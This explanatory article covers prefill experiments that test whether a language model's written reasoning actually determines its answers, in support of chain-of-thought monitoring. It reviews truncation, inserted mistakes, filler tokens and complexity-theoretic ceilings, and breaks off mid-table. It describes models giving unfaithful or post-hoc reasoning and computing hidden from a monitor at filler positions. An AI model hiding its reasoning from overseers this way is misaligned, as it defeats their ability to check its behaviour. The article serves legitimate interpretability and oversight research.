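# Prefilling a model's reasoning to test whether its chain of thought determines the answer

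## What is a prefill intervention, and what question does it answer?

Large language models often write out reasoning before they answer. A prefill intervention is an experiment in which a researcher writes part of that reasoning for the model, lets the model finish, and checks whether the answer changes. The aim is to find out whether the answer depends on the written reasoning or whether the model would have reached it anyway.

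*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of intended misbehaviour, alongside other safety methods. Such monitoring is informative only if the reasoning shapes what the model does next, as *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) points out.

### How a model writes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Chatbots work this way too. A conversation reaches the model as one sequence, with control tokens marking where each speaker's turn begins and ends, as described in Hugging Face's programming guide *Chat templates*.

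Each run of the model is a forward pass, in which information moves up through a fixed stack of layers. At every layer, the computation for each token can use information from the tokens before it. *Decode-Branch Transformers* (2026) describes the standard design, in which the software stores the intermediate results for all earlier tokens and reuses them to process each new one.

A model uses the same number of layers for a hard problem as for an easy one. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) builds its theory on this fact. A longer input makes the computation wider but never deeper, so one pass can carry out only a limited number of sequential steps. To go further, the model has to write an intermediate result as a token. The next pass then starts again at the bottom layer with that result among its inputs. Korbak and colleagues compare this to working memory, since in the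 transformer, the usual architecture, information from the upper layers has no other way back to the lower ones.

The chain of thought, or chain for short, is the reasoning text between the question and the final answer. Early users got one by asking for it in the prompt. Developers now train reasoning models to write a long chain before they answer, typically with reinforcement learning that rewards a correct final answer. In these models, one special token usually opens the chain and another closes it before the answer. This boundary is clear enough that *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), a study of how models decide whether to use a tool, treats the first token after the closing token as the point of decision.

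### Writing in the model's turn

The model receives tokens and no separate record of who wrote them. A researcher can therefore put text after the marker that opens the model's turn, leave out the marker that would end it, and let the model carry on from there. The inserted text is a prefill. (Engineers also use "prefill" for the stage at which a model processes the whole prompt at once, before it generates anything. That is a different thing, and only the inserted text matters here.)

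The prefill's position determines whether the model can add to the reasoning before it answers. In Hugging Face's software, text placed in the reasoning field leaves the reasoning open, so the model can add more steps. This set-up is a forced continuation. Text placed in the answer field closes the reasoning first. Researchers use this to get a forced answer, where they supply a chain, close it, and make the model answer at once. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) do much the same in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* by adding the cue "The final result is" to a partial chain.

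A prefill intervention requires control over the model's own turn, which some developers no longer allow. Anthropic returns an error when a user tries to prefill a reply from Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* states that the model returns its reasoning in separate blocks, which are empty by default, and that programmers must pass those blocks back unmodified when the model is using tools. Outsiders can still run the experiment on any model whose weights they can download.

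### Two routes from the question to the answer

When the model writes its answer, it can use both the question and the chain of thought. The question can therefore affect the answer indirectly, by shaping the chain, or directly, through computation inside the model that doesn't depend on the written steps.

In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) draw the relationship between question, reasoning and answer as a causal graph with two extreme cases. In a "causal chain", the question affects the answer only through the reasoning. In a "common cause" structure, the question produces both the reasoning and the answer, and the reasoning only explains a belief the model already held. They expect real models to do a mixture of the two. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran the first systematic set of such tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They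 call reasoning "post-hoc" when it comes after the answer is already settled, and they warn that reasoning can come before an answer without causing it.

You can't tell these cases apart by reading the chain, though you can judge whether its reasoning is convincing. In either case, you would expect to see a tidy derivation that ends in 29, followed by the answer 29. Collecting thousands of transcripts doesn't help, because the question influences both the chain and the answer, so the two will tend to agree even if neither affects the other.

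Researchers can test whether a model's chain of thought affects its answer by changing the chain while keeping the question fixed. If the model gets its answer entirely from the question, the answer should stay the same. If the chain contributes, some change to it will change the answer. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) describes a simple version of this test, with a model that makes navigation decisions from images of the road. The researchers intercept the model's reasoning and insert a fixed passage that concludes in favour of turning right. The images, the instructions and the model's parameters stay the same, so any change in the decision must come from the passage.

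Fu and colleagues tested GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, for both routes to the answer: through the chain of thought and directly from the question. To test the route through the chain, they put random content into parts of it. Accuracy fell from 0.816 to 0.040 on multiplication, but only from 0.998 to 0.994 on addition. To test the direct route, they kept the chain and added a misleading remark to the question, of the form "I think the answer is w". Accuracy on addition then fell to 0.826, while accuracy on multiplication did not fall. GPT-4 apparently relied on its written steps for multiplication and mostly did not use them for addition. I don't expect these numbers to carry over to current models, but the contrast shows why each task has to be tested separately.

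### The size of the effect

For a single question, the effect of swapping one chain for another is

P(answer | question, do(chain = c)) − P(answer | question, do(chain = c′))

Here c is usually the model's own chain and c′ is the replacement. The "do" notation, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that someone set the chain to that text instead of letting the model write it. Zhao and colleagues apply the same kind of difference to single steps of a chain, comparing the original step with a copy whose numbers they changed slightly.

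He et al. define the load-bearing gap as a model's accuracy on a set of questions with its own chains of thought minus its accuracy with replacement chains. If a model gets 80% right with its own chains and 50% right with the replacements, the gap is 30 percentage points.

Both quantities depend on the replacement as much as on the original. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports tests with two replacements. For each pair of model and dataset, the researchers took 50 responses in which the model had been correct. In one condition they replaced the chain with "...", and in the other they edited it to contain a mistake that implied the opposite answer. The first condition tests whether the model can answer without the information in the chain, and the second tests whether it can resist wrong information. A model that can solve the problem unaided might answer correctly with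 the dots and still follow the mistake.

### What the model rebuilds from the text

A prefill changes the model's internal state as well as the visible text. The model computes that state at every token of the prefill, just as it would have if it had written the text itself. *Therefore I am. I Think* relies on this property, which means that a single pass over a finished transcript recovers the state the model had at each point while writing it.

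Pasting a model's own chain back in, token for token, should therefore change nothing except the random choice of the next token. For a given question and chain, the model's probabilities are the same whoever wrote the chain, so the "do" in the formula adds nothing further. Prefilling lets the experimenter try chains that the model would almost never write for that question.

Changing the text of a chain of thought also changes the model's internal states from the first altered token onwards, since each state depends only on the text up to that point. This matters because the original states may have held information that the words did not express. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) provides evidence of this from GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. The researchers copied the internal state at individual tokens of a chain into a run where the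 model was answering the same question directly. This sometimes led the model to the correct answer even though the original chain was wrong.

So replacing a chain with dots removes both the sentences and whatever the model had worked out while writing them. If accuracy then falls, we can't tell from that alone which loss caused it.

### A worked example

A model is asked how many pens a teacher has left after giving away 7 from three boxes of 12. The model writes that three boxes of 12 make 36 pens and that taking away 7 leaves 29, then answers 29.

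The researcher changes 36 to 46 in the first step and deletes everything after that step, so that the model can't copy 29 from the original chain. The model then continues from the altered step. If it follows the chain, it subtracts 7 from 46 and answers 39. If it ignores the altered number, or notices the mistake and corrects it, it answers 29.

For a fair comparison, the researcher also runs the model from the same cut-off point with 36 left in place. In an invented example, the model answers 29 in 97 of 100 runs with the correct number and in 20 of 100 with the altered one. The effect on how often the model answers 29 is then 0.97 − 0.20 = 0.77.

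The other answers help explain why the model gives 29 less often. If 39 appears in 75 of the altered runs, the model was carrying the inserted number through the calculation. If the wrong answers are scattered over 17, 31 and 52, the edit probably just confused the model. The effect on 29 would be equally large in both cases, but the answer would follow the content of the chain only in the first.

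An answer of 29 is ambiguous in another way. A model that writes "wait, three times 12 is 36" has read the chain closely enough to find the error, but a model whose answer was 29 from the start may not have used the chain at all. Only the text of the continuation hints at which happened.

### Load-bearing and faithful

A chain is load-bearing if changing its content changes the final answer. In the example, the chain is load-bearing if the model's answer changes from 29 to 39. The answer can depend on the chain to varying degrees, and more on some steps than on others.

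A chain of thought is faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". This definition comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which covers explanations of language models in general. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They argue that human judgement measures plausibility, not faithfulness, because people who already understood how the model worked would not need the explanation.

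A prefill intervention directly tests whether a chain is load-bearing, which is a weaker claim than that it is faithful. Suppose the question about pens came with a note saying that the teacher expects the answer 39. Swayed by the note, the model writes that three boxes of 12 make 46 pens, subtracts 7, and answers 39 without mentioning the note. If a researcher changes 46 to 36 and the model then answers 29, the chain is load-bearing, but it is still not faithful because it leaves out the reason the model wrote 46.

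He and colleagues prove results about how much accuracy a model can keep without the content of its chain. These results don't require the chain to be faithful, or even readable by a human. Conversely, a chain can be faithful without determining the answer. A model might multiply and subtract internally, write down those two steps as an accurate description, and then ignore any edit to them. Lanham and colleagues allow for this when they note that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, though they think there are fewer ways for reasoning to be unfaithful when it isn't post-hoc.

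Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Any explanation simplifies the process it describes, so a thorough search will always find some input where the explanation doesn't match the process. They prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is for a particular model and task, or for a particular kind of input, and whether that is faithful enough for its intended use.

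## Which edits did the first systematic tests use, and what did they find?

Lanham and colleagues could not independently observe how their model reached an answer, so they could not check its chain of thought against the real process. Instead, they listed ways a chain could be unfaithful and designed an edit to expose each one. A chain that passed every test could still be unfaithful in some way they hadn't thought of.

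Their main worry was post-hoc reasoning. They looked for it by cutting the chain short, which they call early answering, and by adding mistakes. They also considered that a chain might help only because it gives the model more tokens to compute over, with the useful work happening out of sight. To test that, they replaced the chain with dots. (A further test paraphrased the chain, in case the choice of words carried a hidden code.)

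### The model and the questions

The model was a 175-billion-parameter assistant that Anthropic had trained on human feedback to be helpful. The researchers chose eight multiple-choice tasks where they expected written reasoning to help. AQuA contains algebra word problems, and LogiQA contains logic questions from the Chinese civil service examination. ARC Easy, ARC Challenge and OpenBookQA cover school science. MMLU contains exam questions in 57 subjects, HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the right continuation of a text, and TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions.

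For each question, the model wrote 100 chains of thought, with some randomness in the choice of words. The chains were short by today's standards, averaging four sentences, and 89% had between three and six. The researchers then added a human turn asking for "the single, most likely answer" and wrote the start of the model's reply so that the next token would be the letter of an option. They then measured the probability the model gave each letter.

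### Cutting the chain short

Early answering turns a four-sentence chain of thought into five versions: an empty one, the first sentence alone, the first two, the first three, and the whole chain. The researchers asked the model for an answer after each version and recorded whether it matched the answer after the whole chain. Since that final answer may itself be wrong, the test measures whether the answer changes, not whether it is correct. If the answer stops changing after the first sentence, the model had probably settled on it before writing the other three.

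The area over the curve (AOC) turns these matches into one number per task. Plot the fraction of the chain shown to the model along the bottom, and the fraction of answers that match the final one up the side. If Aₙ is the area under this curve for chains of n sentences, and wₙ is the fraction of chains with that length, then

AOC = Σ wₙ (1 − Aₙ)

A score of 0 means that cutting the chain never changed the answer. A higher score means less post-hoc reasoning.

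In an invented task, half the chains have four sentences and half have three. For the four-sentence chains, 40% of answers match with no chain, rising to 50%, 70%, 90% and 100% as each sentence is added. Joining these points with straight lines gives four strips, each 0.25 wide, with average heights of 0.45, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95. The area under the curve is 0.25 × 2.80 = 0.70, which leaves 0.30 above it. For the three-sentence chains, the match rates are 60%, 70%, 90% and 100%. The area under that curve is (0.65 + 0.80 + 0.95) ÷ 3 = 0.80, which leaves 0.20 above it. The score for the task is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.25.

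In practice the score can't get close to 1, because the answer given after the whole chain always matches the original and a guess sometimes matches by luck. By the same arithmetic, a model that guessed at random among five options until it saw the last of four sentences would score 0.70. The model also almost always states its answer near the end of the chain, so some of the score comes from deleting that statement rather than any reasoning.

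### Adding mistakes

For the other test of post-hoc reasoning, the researchers had a second model, pretrained but not trained on human feedback, rewrite one sentence of a chain to include an error. They kept the original chain up to that sentence, inserted the faulty version, and deleted the rest. The assistant completed the chain from there, and the researchers asked for the final answer in a new turn, as before.

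In Lanham and colleagues' example from AQuA, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2%. The faulty sentence changed 24% to 20%. The model then calculated 6%, which wasn't an option, and chose 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues describe this as picking the closest option, though 7.2% is slightly closer. Multiple-choice questions make the test harder to interpret, because a model that reasons correctly from an error often reaches a number that isn't among the options.

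### The results

| Task | Accuracy without chain (%) | Accuracy with chain (%) | Gain (points) | AOC, early answering | AOC, adding mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AQuA | 28 | 43 | 15.32 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA | 42 | 43 | 1.02 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU | 68 | 71 | 3.77 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag | 71 | 66 | −4.69 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA | 59 | 63 | 4.38 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| OpenBookQA | 82 | 84 | 2.71 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
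| ARC Challenge | 88 | 90 | 2.28 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy | 96 | 96 | 0.77 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The same model's answers depended on its chain much more for some tasks than for others. On AQuA, the chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time, and early answers rarely matched the final one until the last two steps. On the two ARC tasks and OpenBookQA, the chain changed the answer less than 10% of the time.

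Adding mistakes gave a higher score than early answering on every task. A false sentence can lead the model to a different answer, while a missing sentence only removes information. But the model also wrote a new ending after each added mistake, which can change the answer even when the earlier sentences are correct, and the score doesn't subtract that variation. Some of the edits may also not have been real errors, which would lower the score. The researchers judged that at least 80% of the inserted sentences contained a plausible mistake. The ranking of the tasks is almost the same on both tests, and it is more trustworthy than the difference between the two scores.

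You can't tell how much a model depends on its chain from how much the chain improves its accuracy. LogiQA has the second-highest score on both tests, yet the chain adds only about one percentage point of accuracy. This can happen because the chain corrects some answers and spoils others. Suppose the model gets 42 of 100 questions right without a chain, and that writing one corrects 15 wrong answers and spoils 14 right ones. It now gets 43 right, although the chain changed its answer on at least 29 questions. On HellaSwag, the chain spoiled more answers than it corrected.

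Lanham and colleagues suggest two reasons why AQuA and LogiQA stand out. The model does poorly on both without a chain of thought, so it may need the chain more on these tasks. Both also involve logical reasoning, where it may be clearer that the conclusion should follow from the steps. The researchers favour the first reason because their experiments on model size showed that reliance on the chain depends on the model as well as the task.

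In a companion paper released at the same time, *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) used the same two tests to compare ordinary chains with reasoning that splits a question into subquestions. The model changed its answer more often when they damaged the subquestion reasoning than when they damaged an ordinary chain.

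### Larger models changed their answers less

The researchers then repeated the measurement on a series of models with up to 175 billion parameters. To save computation, they used a single point on the curve, how often the answer with the full chain differs from the answer with no chain. This number had closely predicted the full scores on the eight tasks.

The 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model on seven of the eight tasks, and more often than every other model on six. The models below 13 billion parameters gained little or no accuracy from a chain of thought, and the researchers suspect they couldn't yet use one.

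Lanham and colleagues checked the trend on addition, varying the difficulty by asking for sums of 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers, each with two or three digits. Larger models changed their answers less often on every version, and models of a given size changed theirs less often on the easier sums. A model seems to depend most on its chain when it can do the task with one but not without one. The researchers concluded that someone who needs faithful reasoning might choose a less capable model. That is of little help to anyone who wants to monitor the most capable models, though harder tasks should make those models rely more on the chain.

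A model that is right both with and without its chain of thought gives the same answer both times, so this measure partly tracks accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) examines this problem in other model families.

### Answering at once or reasoning on

Early answering is a forced-answer test because the model must answer as soon as the shortened chain ends. Jia and Mu object to asking for that answer in a separate turn, since the model can then work it out again from the question. If it does, an unchanged answer doesn't show that the model would have ignored the damaged chain while reasoning. They instead use forced continuation, where the model keeps writing from an altered step.

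The objection has some force, but less than it first seems to. In the 2023 tests the reply was a single letter, so the model could redo the problem only within one forward pass. That is easy on ARC Easy, where it scored 96% with no chain, and hard on AQuA, where it scored 28%. Forced continuation also leaves the question in the context, and a model that goes on writing has far more room to redo the work than a one-letter answer allows, but the experimenter can often see it doing so. The test that added mistakes combined the two methods, since the model first continued the damaged chain and then answered in a new turn.

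The choice of method also affects which parts of a chain appear to matter. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, compared both methods on 20 solutions to ten difficult mathematics problems. The solutions came from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and averaged 144 sentences. For the forced answers, they stopped the model at each sentence, added a phrase announcing the final answer, and collected 100 answers. They counted a sentence as important if including it changed the distribution of answers. By this measure, sentences that carried out calculations were the most important.

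They then let the model continue. At each position, they compared 100 continuations that kept the original sentence with continuations where the model had written something with a different meaning. This time, sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work had larger effects than calculations.

The difference makes sense because forcing an answer can miss the effect of an early decision. Suppose a model decides to convert a number to another base, and then needs 40 lines of arithmetic. An answer forced just before or just after that decision will probably be wrong, so the decision seems to have no effect. The line that completes the arithmetic appears to matter instead, even though the model was bound to write it once it had chosen that plan. Ten problems are too few to establish which sentences matter in general, but the two methods disagreed about the same chains.

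Forced answers are still useful for finding when an answer first becomes available. *Drop the Act* (2026) defines a "commitment point", by which the model already gives the correct answer if made to stop, and calls everything after it performative. This tests whether the model keeps writing after its answer is recoverable, but not whether the visible steps caused the answer, which *Drop the Act* treats as a separate kind of faithfulness.

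Researchers can also make the truncation test more sensitive by using probabilities. *LIFT* (2025) scores step i of a chain r₁, …, rₙ, for a question q and an answer a, as

log p(a | q, r₁, …, rₙ) − log p(a | q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

This score is the drop in the log-probability of the answer when step i and everything after it are missing. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the model's preferred answer stays the same, so early answering records no change, but this score is log 1.5, or about 0.41. *LIFT* also gives a reason to prefer cutting steps to editing them, because an inserted step may be unnatural or inconsistent with the rest, and that alone can affect the answer.

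### Dots in place of the chain

The filler-token test checks whether the model's answer depends on the content of the chain or only on its length. Lanham and colleagues replaced the chain with a row of identical tokens, each a space followed by three dots. They tried lengths from zero up to that of the longest chain they had sampled for each question, in steps of five tokens.

Accuracy didn't rise with the number of dots on any task, as it should have if extra computation explained the benefit of a chain of thought. It fell slightly on TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA, perhaps because long rows of dots were unlike anything in the model's training data. The researchers concluded that models don't use extra tokens alone for helpful but unstated reasoning.

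Sachan (2023), in *LLMs are mostly not helped by filler tokens*, reported similar experiments from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 gained nothing from filler tokens. GPT-4 gained about 10 percentage points on GSM8K's word problems, and a second version of the prompt gave a similar result. GPT-4 showed no clear gain on three other mathematical tasks. Sachan found the GSM8K gain surprising and did not explain it.

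There was good reason to expect filler tokens to help little, because the experimenter fixes them in advance, so they can't carry intermediate results as written steps can. They only add positions where the model can compute in parallel. Sachan's example of a task that could benefit is finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The usual method needs each remainder before it can find the next, but a model with enough extra positions could check many possible divisors at once.

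Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that a transformer can learn to use dots in this way. They trained a small, 34-million-parameter model on a puzzle called 3SUM, in which the model must decide whether any three items in a list, each made of digits, add up to zero in every digit, ignoring tens. With 12 items, the model reached 100% accuracy when it had dots before the answer. Without dots it reached 66%, close to guessing, even after five times as many training steps. On a related pair-matching puzzle, accuracy was 78.7% with no intermediate tokens, 93.6% with filler and 95.1% with a written chain of thought.

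The model benefited from dots only with the right training data. Half the examples contained written chains that split the puzzle into sums of pairs, none of which depended on another. When Pfau and colleagues trained only on dots, accuracy on a longer version of the puzzle stayed at about 71%, no better than with an immediate answer. The model also failed to benefit from dots when the written chains had later steps that depended on earlier results. Most human reasoning has that dependent form, so the researchers thought the language models of the time were unlikely to have learned to use dots from ordinary text.

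### Newer models gain from filler

By late 2025 that expectation was wrong for many leading models. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, another Redwood Research study, Greenblatt (2025) tested models on 907 mostly easy math competition problems. The models had to answer with a number immediately, with no written reasoning. In one condition the prompt included the numbers from 1 to 300 after the problem, and in another it stated the problem five times.

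| Model | No filler (%) | Counting to 300 (%) | Problem stated five times (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2 | 51.0 | 51.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0 | 44.0 | 42.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4 | 46.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3 235B | 31.6 | 32.7 | 35.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0 | 29.1 | 31.0 |
| GPT-4 | 16.6 | 16.9 | 16.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.9 | 10.6 | 11.4 |

The gains for the two Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro are far too large to be chance. For Claude Opus 4.5, the probability of a difference this big by luck is about 4 in 10 million. Rows of dots and meaningless Latin text worked about as well as counting. On generated arithmetic problems, counting to 100 raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 46.8% to 58.7%, and stating the problem ten times raised it to 59.8%. Repeating the problem was generally more reliable than counting, especially for weaker models. The earliest model with a measurable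 gain was Claude Opus 3, which rose from 19.2% to 21.9% with repeated problems.

A reader suggested that the prompt might have encouraged the model to try harder, since it described the filler as extra space to process the problem. Greenblatt tested this on Claude Opus 4.5 and found that the filler tokens themselves raised accuracy. Accuracy was 45.8% with the announcement but no filler, almost the same as the baseline, and 50.4% with the filler but no announcement.

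In these experiments the filler was in the user's message. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, prefilled it in the model's own turn wherever the developer allowed this. Filler that counted to 100 raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 71.8% to 81.8% on four-digit multiplication and from 45.8% to 57.0% on arithmetic. Results varied across the 13 models. DeepSeek V3.2 gained 7.3 points on multiplication and nothing on arithmetic, and GLM-5 showed no significant gain on either. The largest rise, from 61.7% to 91.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, is hard to interpret because the developer doesn't allow prefilling for that model, which may have skewed the sample of responses.

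Filler can also lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to reasoning. Baherwani and colleagues found that lists of animals, fruits or colours cut Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication accuracy from 90.6% to almost zero, as the model dropped the short answer format and wrote long replies. In Greenblatt's arithmetic test, counting lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 53.2% to 31.8%, although repeating the problem raised it to 68.3%. A poor result with one type of filler on one task is therefore weak evidence that a model can't use extra tokens.

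### What happens at the filler tokens

Filler could raise accuracy without the model working on the question there, because the extra tokens also change the positions of other tokens and how the model spreads its attention. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) examined the internals of two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. On small systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. Filler before the question gave no gain. That fits with the model working on the question at the filler positions, because a token can only use information from the tokens before it.

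They also transplanted the internal state at the dots from a run on one question into a run on another. The two questions might add the same number to different facts, such as the ages at which two people died. After the transplant, the first question's answer rose from about 96th to about 11th in the second run's ranking of possible answers, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. Since the visible dots were the same in both runs, the transplanted states must have carried information about the first question that the model used.

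However, Baherwani and colleagues found that when Qwen3-235B did multiplication with no worked examples in the prompt, the gain from filler remained even after they blocked the filler from using any earlier text. That gain can't have come from the model working on the question during the filler. Filler seems to help in more than one way, and researchers have to establish which one applies for each model and task.

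Lanham and colleagues' 2023 finding that extra tokens alone don't help still holds for the model and tasks they tested, but not for many recent models. Extra tokens do help those models, though usually much less than written reasoning does. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of Greenblatt's competition problems when it could reason, and filler closed only about an eighth of the gap between answering immediately and reasoning in full.

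Filler tokens can improve accuracy even though they contain no reasoning, which affects how to interpret any experiment that replaces a chain of thought with dots. For Claude Opus 4.5 on those problems, accuracy falls by about 45 points when the chain is replaced with an empty one and by about 40 when it is replaced with filler. The extra tokens account for the 5 or 6 point difference.

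## How much accuracy is lost when the reasoning is removed, cut short or scrambled?

On Greenblatt's competition problems, Claude Opus 4.5 kept about half of its accuracy when it had to answer without writing any reasoning. The model may be unusually good at working things out in a single pass, or many of the problems may need few steps. He and colleagues offer a way to separate these explanations. They prove a task-dependent limit on how well any transformer can do without the content of its chain of thought. They also erased, shortened and shuffled the chains of real models to see how far accuracy falls.

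### The ceiling of a task

The limit comes from the theory of Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple gates such as AND, OR and NOT. A circuit's size is how many gates it has. Its depth is the largest number of gates that a signal can pass through, one after another, before it reaches the output. Gates that don't depend on each other can operate at the same time, so depth measures how many steps must happen in sequence.

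He and colleagues call a family of circuits shallow if its depth stays constant as the input gets longer and its size grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. They also allow majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1, so a circuit can count in one step. Complexity theorists call this class TC⁰. Shallow circuits can multiply, divide and sort, but they have difficulty when each step needs the result of the previous one and there is no shortcut.

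The ceiling of a task is the highest accuracy that a shallow circuit can reach on it. For questions x of length n with correct answers y(x),

ceiling(n) = max P(C(x) = y(x)), over circuits C with depth at most d and size at most nˢ

The values of d and s have to stay fixed as n grows. Otherwise, for any single length, a large enough circuit could list every question with its answer, and every ceiling would be 1.

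A task's ceiling is the highest accuracy a model could in principle reach without a chain of thought, so any accuracy above it has to come from the chain. If the ceiling is 1, the model could solve the task without a chain. He et al. call a task "maximally serial" when its ceiling is no higher than chance.

### Why accuracy without the chain can't exceed the ceiling

He and colleagues call a replacement "erasing" if it doesn't depend on what the chain said. Filler tokens, random tokens, copies of the question and an empty chain all qualify. Their necessity theorem limits the accuracy that can survive any erasing replacement, which also sets a minimum for the load-bearing gap:

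accuracy(replaced) ≤ ceiling, and therefore gap ≥ accuracy(own chain) − ceiling

Suppose a model scores 90% with its own chains of thought on a task where it could score at most 30% without them, however its developers trained it. Erasing the chains must then lower its accuracy by at least 60 percentage points.

1. One forward pass is a shallow circuit. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that constant depth is enough for all the arithmetic inside a fixed number of layers.
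2. The model may have spent thousands of passes writing its chain, but the researcher discards that text, and the replacement would have been the same whatever it said. The model's answers therefore have the same distribution as if it had never written a chain.
3. That leaves three operations: making the replacement, running one pass over the question and the replacement, and picking an answer from the resulting probabilities. Each one is shallow. (To pick an answer, a circuit only needs running totals of the probabilities and a random number to compare them with.) Joining a fixed number of shallow circuits end to end gives another shallow circuit.
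4. By definition, no shallow circuit scores above the ceiling.

The same reasoning limits how closely a shallow program that reads the question could imitate the model's chains. Replacing the model's chains with the program's text can change accuracy by at most the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference in the probability that the program and the model give to any set of chains. The program's text counts as an erasing replacement, so accuracy with it can't exceed the ceiling. In the example above, the distance would therefore have to be at least 0.6, so no shallow program could imitate that model's chains closely.

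### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies only if a shallow circuit can produce the replacement reasoning. It doesn't apply if a researcher pastes in a correct solution from another reasoning model, because that text contains the results of the other model's sequential work. The answer must also be a fixed number of tokens long, because a model that writes a long answer can reason while writing it.

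The theorem also assumes that the model stores each number with a precision that grows with the logarithm of the input length, which is enough for a layer to count across the whole input. He and colleagues prove a second version for models whose precision stays constant. One pass is weaker in that case, and can't do much better than chance at telling whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s.

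The known ceilings on what a transformer can compute in a single pass apply when questions keep getting longer and the number of layers stays fixed. At any one length, a transformer with enough layers might do all the steps in one pass. Ordinary benchmark questions don't come in ever-longer versions, and nobody knows the ceiling for a set of competition problems.

The theorem doesn't rely on any unproved conjecture, but working out a particular ceiling often does. For their main test task, He and colleagues assume that NC¹ is not contained in TC⁰, which is a standard assumption in complexity theory. The depth of NC¹ circuits can grow with the logarithm of the input length, and the conjecture is that some problems need that extra depth. They use a slightly stronger form, in which shallow TC⁰ circuits fail at every sufficiently large input length. Under the usual form, their bounds would still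 hold for infinitely many lengths.

### A task with no shortcut

The test task is the word problem for A₅, the set of 60 rearrangements of five objects that you can make with an even number of swaps. The model receives a sequence of n of these rearrangements and has to name the single one that has the same effect as doing them all in order. A random guess is right 1 time in 60, an accuracy of 0.0167.

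With a chain, the task is easy because the model writes down the combined rearrangement after each new element, so each step only combines two known things. Without a chain, there is apparently no way to avoid working through the elements in order. If the task were to add numbers modulo 60, order wouldn't matter and a shallow circuit could total them all at once. A₅ also lacks the partial shortcut available when the task uses all 120 rearrangements of five objects, where a circuit could count how many in the sequence were odd and rule out half the possible answers, raising the accuracy ceiling from 1/120 to 1/60.

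The conjecture implies only that shallow circuits fail on some inputs, so He et al. also had to show that they fail on nearly all of them. They take any sequence g₁, …, gₙ, choose random rearrangements h₀, …, hₙ, and replace each gᵢ with hᵢ₋₁⁻¹gᵢhᵢ. The new sequence is completely random, but the inserted terms cancel between neighbours, so anyone who knows h₀ and hₙ can recover the original answer. If a shallow circuit did even slightly better than 1 in 60 on random sequences, you could solve every input by running the circuit on many randomized copies at once and combining the results, which the conjecture rules out.

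He and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to write a chain of thought and then answer. With their chains, the models had an accuracy of 1.000 at every length up to 128. When the researchers replaced the chains with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to chance, between 0.0148 and 0.0188. Models trained further with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer scored 0.709 to 0.804 with their chains and 0.014 to 0.019 without them.

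These numbers match the theorem, but the theorem doesn't explain all of them. He and colleagues also trained models to answer in a single pass, giving them the correct running result at every position during training. These models could track about 8 elements with two layers, about 30 with four and about 110 with eight. A four-layer model can therefore learn to combine 8 elements without a chain. The four-layer models trained on chains still fell to chance at that length when the chains were removed, because they had never learned another method.

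Erasing the chain also left models at chance when the researchers trained them on addition modulo 60, a task that has a shortcut and a ceiling of 1. Accuracy can therefore fall by nearly 100 points when the chain is erased, even on a task that doesn't need one.

### The same problem in words

He and colleagues then gave the A₅ problem to Qwen3 models, open-weight reasoning models from Alibaba. They presented each rearrangement as a rotation of an object, with a table showing the orientation it produced from every starting position. The model had to name the final orientation from 60 possibilities. They also tested addition modulo 60 in the same format, A₄ × Z₅ (another 60-element group with a shortcut), and counting marked items in a list. They replaced the chains, which could be up to 2,048 tokens long, with filler of the same length.

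| Task for Qwen3-32B | Ceiling | n = 4: chain / filler | n = 8: chain / filler | n = 16: chain / filler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A₅ | 1/60 | 0.62 / 0.01 | 0.29 / 0.01 | 0.04 / 0.02 |
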